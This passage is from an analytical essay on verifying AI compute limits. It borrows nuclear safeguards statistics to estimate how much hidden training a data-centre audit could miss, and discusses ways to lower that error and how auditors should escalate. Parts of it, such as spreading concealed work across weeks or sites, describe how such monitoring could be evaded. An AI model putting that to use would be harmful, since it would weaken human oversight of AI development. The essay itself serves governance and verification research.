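At a single data centre the chips are easy to count, but it is hard to tell how much of their time the declared work needed. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, and the estimate of the chip time explained by declared work has a standard error of 10 per cent. For work at around 40 per cent utilisation, this is equivalent to misjudging utilisation by about four percentage points.

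chip-days available = 100,000 × 90 = 9 million

σ = 9 million × 0.10 = 0.9 million chip-days

detection limit = 3.3 × 0.9 million ≈ 3.0 million chip-days

An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the limit is:

3.0 million × 3.4 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The auditor would detect about 10²⁶ operations of hidden work 95 per cent of the time, but would detect half that amount, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only 50 per cent of the time.

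| Scale | Total | Standard error | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million H100e | 5 per cent (assumed) | 3.3 million H100e |
| Country (China) | 2.8 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e (from ChinaTalk's range) | 3.0 million H100e, or up to 4.7 million allowing for skew |
| Company, all sites open | 100,000 registered chips | 3 chips (assuming one mistake in 10,000) | About 10 chips |
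| Data centre, 90 days | 9 million chip-days | 10 per cent (assumed) | 3.0 million chip-days, or about 10²⁶ operations |

In September 2024 the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100s. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, and the same 10 per cent error there would give a limit of 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expresses capacity as the number of times a site could train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest site of December 2025 could train it more than 20 times a month. A 10 per cent error could hide a third of that site's capacity over three months, enough to train GPT-4 about 20 times.

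### Legal thresholds and frontier models

The data centre's limit of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. It equals the reporting threshold that Longterm Wiki gives for the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed later that year, uses the same number. The limit is a hundred times the 10²⁴ operations above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs.

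The auditor would need a standard error of 1 per cent to detect a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations at this data centre, and 0.1 per cent to detect one of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues point out that a threshold becomes harder to verify as it shrinks relative to all AI computing, because violations can then fall within the margin of error.

Frontier training runs are harder to compare, since developers rarely publish how much computing they used. Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as ones known to have used more than 10²⁵ operations, then estimates their computing from whatever the developer has disclosed. By its figures, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷, but also reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.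 Hiding a run the size of Grok 4's would take up the whole margin of error at five data centres, each with 100,000 H100s, for 90 days.

Many leading models may need much less. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article states that most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, such as Mythos, may have used more.

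If so, the margin of error at one data centre is large enough to hide the training of most of that year's Claude models. It would not necessarily hide the earlier experiments, but a developer who already had or had stolen the training recipe could skip most of them.

### Lowering the limit

Like a hydrologist, the auditor gains most by improving the least accurate measurement. If the count of chip-hours has an error of 2 per cent and the estimate of utilisation has an error of 10 per cent, the combined error is 10.2 per cent. Counting chip-hours perfectly would reduce the combined error only to 10 per cent, so re-running samples of the declared work to measure utilisation would help far more.

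A second estimate, perhaps from power use, would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, the average of the two would have an error of 7.1 per cent. But both estimates may rely on the same description of the declared work, and if that description is misleading, they will be wrong in the same direction. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average would be 8.7 per cent.

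More frequent balances help mainly against sudden violations, as at a plutonium plant. In one week, the data centre has 700,000 chip-days available, so a 10 per cent error gives a limit of 230,000 chip-days, or about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the operator spreads the hidden work over three months, the auditor has to add the weeks together. Bonner and colleagues give the formula for the error in a sum of n measurements:

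σ² of the sum = n × (random error)² + n² × (shared error)²

If the weekly error of 10 per cent consists of a random error of 6 per cent and a shared error of 8 per cent that repeats every week (√(6² + 8²) = 10), then over 13 weeks the random part shrinks to 1.7 per cent of the 13-week total, while the shared part stays at 8 per cent. The combined error is then 8.2 per cent, and adding more weeks cannot reduce it below 8 per cent.

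| Change at the data centre | Standard error | Detection limit (operations over 90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Better estimate of utilisation | 5% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Two independent estimates, averaged | 7.1% | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 13 weekly balances, all errors random | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 13 weekly balances, mostly shared errors | 8.2% | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 13 weekly balances, all errors shared | 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

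The last two rows are probably the most realistic, because a training run uses much the same code every week, so an auditor who misjudges its utilisation once will keep misjudging it.

Nuclear inspectors also had to learn that annual balances are better than monthly ones at detecting a loss that a thief has spread over time to make it as hard as possible to detect. In the 1980s, before analysis showed this, some experts had expected monthly balances to detect more losses. Researchers later combined a test for sudden losses with one for slow losses.

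Bonner and colleagues simulated such tests on twelve monthly balances, with a constant monthly loss of 0.3 times the monthly standard error. When most of the error came from measuring a large stock, the best practical test caught the loss 74 per cent of the time. An error in one month's closing stock largely cancels, because the same figure is the next month's opening stock. With a smaller stock, repeated errors in the flows mattered more, and no practical test caught the loss more than 13 per cent of the time. Even the best possible test, which requires knowing the pattern of the loss in advance, caught it only 15 per cent of the time. A data centre resembles the less favourable case, because chip-hours cannot be stored and so there is no closing stock whose errors could cancel.

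Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the same problem. It divides 2025 into the periods before, during and after the American ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, and applies one shared random factor to all three. If each period had its own independent random factor, high and low values would partly cancel and the annual total would look too certain.

### When models need less computing

As training becomes more efficient, a developer can train a more capable model within a fixed detection limit of 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in about two years, which would fit within the limit. To keep the same margin, the auditor would have to reduce the standard error from 10 to 1 per cent in those two years.

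Developers have improved their models without always making training runs larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT model used to be roughly 100 times larger than the one before. OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5, whose main training would have required 10²⁷ operations to continue it. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, so the decline doesn't show how fast training needs are falling.

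A fixed limit can become more or less dangerous over time, depending on the purpose of the rule. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations matters less each year if the rule is meant to stop anyone from secretly taking the lead. But if the rule is meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as designing a biological weapon, the same run matters more each year.

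BackslashN worries about the second kind of rule. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if clusters of that size can escape monitoring. A site with about 10,000 H100s, roughly the size that satellites begin to miss, could perform 10²⁶ operations in ten months.

A limit on the models themselves would not become outdated in this way. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning. An auditor also can't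 test a model without knowing that it exists.

### Responding to a suspicious residual

Auditors raise an alarm at half the detection limit, or 1.645 standard errors, so a residual just above the full limit is much stronger evidence than an ordinary alarm. An honest data centre would exceed the full limit in only about one of 2,000 balances. But an auditor who checks 500 data centres every quarter draws up 2,000 balances a year, and would therefore expect about one such result a year from an honest operator. If operators concealed an amount equal to the limit in two of those balances, one of the two would also exceed the limit on average, so an auditor who accused an operator because of such a result would have about even odds of being wrong.

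False alarms are more common if the auditor has underestimated the measurement error. With a true error of 15 per cent instead of 10, about 28 balances a year would exceed the limit even if the operator had declared everything. When Bonner and colleagues allowed for an uncertainty of 30 per cent in the size of the random errors and 50 per cent in the size of the systematic ones, the chance that a running total would reveal one particular loss could be anywhere from 11 to 92 per cent.

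An auditor who makes a false accusation could lose the cooperation that makes the measurements possible, and between rival states the accusation could end the agreement. But waiting is risky too. A third of the data centre can perform 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so two weeks of correspondence would allow another 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the European threshold.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose increasingly severe responses. The auditor first asks for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those that have helped settle arms control disputes. The operator may have forgotten to declare a failed training run and may be able to produce its records.

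If doubts remain, the auditor investigates that site more closely, for example by re-running more of its declared work. Suppose this reduces the error from 10 to 3 per cent. A real gap of 3 million chip-days would then be 11 standard errors from zero, while a gap caused by misjudged utilisation would mostly disappear. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant's stock measured again. That is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records. For a residual just above the limit, a quick investigation seems the right response, because it can clear an honest operator as well as expose a dishonest one.

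The next step is to reveal more of the operator's secrets. Automated checks might normally report only whether the operator has complied. The operator and auditor could agree to let the checks report more, although a few kilobytes may be enough to reveal an algorithm. They could also agree to let people examine the declared work, starting with the operator's own employees and, if necessary, ending with the auditor reading the code. Under nuclear agreements, inspectors can presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could do the same under an AI agreement.

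In extreme cases the auditor could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. Switching off declared clusters would stop a violation there but not at a hidden site.

Baker and colleagues also consider imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, when the evidence remains ambiguous. This is meant to deter operators from combining many small violations into a large one. Suppose an operator hides one standard error's worth of work in each of ten data centres. Each site has only about a one in four chance of raising an alarm, but the hidden work totals 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the errors are independent, adding the ten residuals gives a total more than three of its own standard errors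 from zero. But if the auditor has underestimated how much time the declared work needs at all ten sites, an honest operator will show the same pattern, and even a partial penalty would punish it for the auditor's mistake.
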